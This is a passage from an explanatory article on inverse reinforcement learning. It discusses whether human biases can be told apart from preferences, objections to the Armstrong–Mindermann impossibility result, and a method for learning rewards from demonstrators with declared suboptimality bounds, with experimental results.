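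*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for an AI system that sees a user's choices but not their outcomes. If an option succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes, it seems to the user to succeed 70 per cent of the time. If the user misjudges the other options in the same way, an unbiased user whose options really succeed at the higher rates will make each choice with the same probability, so the system cannot tell the two users apart from their choices. The proof assumes that both users start with the same beliefs and explore in the same way.

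If a user's bias depends on what they already believe, as confirmation bias does, the system can reveal it by making an option the user favours fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and returns to it. This works only if the user was confident in the option beforehand. It can also miss a fixed bias, because a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure reacts to the forced failures just as an unbiased user would. The test also requires making people fail on purpose, which limits where anyone could use it.

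### Objections to the pessimistic view

People constantly infer what others want, and their conclusions often agree, so the problem must be solvable in practice. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but argue that people can solve it only because they share normative assumptions. A designer could try to teach a learner these assumptions by collecting people's judgements about which actions are mistakes. The learner would then have to assume that those judgements are usually right, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

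Another response is to ask people what they prefer. In the comments on *Data for IRL*, a reader who is sceptical of IRL expects comparisons between options to work better than demonstrations. The reader thinks the main obstacles are that people plan badly and know less than the AI system would, and considers dependence on context a minor one. Asking people could avoid some planning errors, because judging a finished plan is often easier than making one. But an answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to it too. Researchers still have to assume that people mostly answer sincerely and understand the options, though this may be easier to defend than assuming that people act optimally.

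A further obstacle described in the same discussion is that even with a good model of how people plan, a learner has to connect the concepts people use to its own description of the world. Learning features from many people's data would not automatically make that connection, since a learned feature may predict behaviour without matching anything people care about.

### Learning from people who are never optimal

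A learner can also do without an exact model of human error if it has a limit on how large the errors are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume a declared bound on how far each demonstrator's behaviour falls short of the optimum. They keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall stays within that demonstrator's bound. As with reward compatibility, the rewards need a common scale.

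If the declared bounds are correct, each new demonstrator can only narrow the set of possible rewards. The aim is to narrow it until the best policy, which nobody demonstrated, is optimal or nearly optimal under every remaining reward. Kim and colleagues give two conditions, either of which guarantees this. One is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small declared bound. The other does not require anyone to be close to optimal, but the demonstrators must be varied enough that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with someone's bound, and the bounds that rule out these rewards must be nearly exact.

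The experiment tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator provided 100 recordings of 40 steps. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, so lower numbers are better.

| What the demonstrators know | Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One portal each, all different | Declared bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
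| One portal each, all different | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| One more portal than the previous demonstrator | Declared bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| One more portal than the previous demonstrator | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

In the first two rows, each demonstrator missed 19 of the 20 portals, but together the demonstrators covered all 20. The maximum-entropy method hardly improved because it fitted one reward to the pooled behaviour, most of which ignored any given portal. In the last two rows, the twentieth demonstrator was optimal.

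Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model that learned from five demonstrators, each able to use only one of five arithmetic tools. The model preferred a correct response to a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from a reward that treats all responses alike.

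The declared bound is the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires. In the yard, the owner's detour earns 1.12 under the opposite weights, while standing beside the neighbour forever would earn 5, so declaring that the owner falls at most 1 short of the optimum rules out those weights at this scale. But we can't tell from the recordings whether the declaration is true, because a perverse owner would produce the same ones. A bound that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing.

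When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on a validation test. The correct answers provide such a test for arithmetic, but for human values someone would first have to decide which behaviour counts as good.
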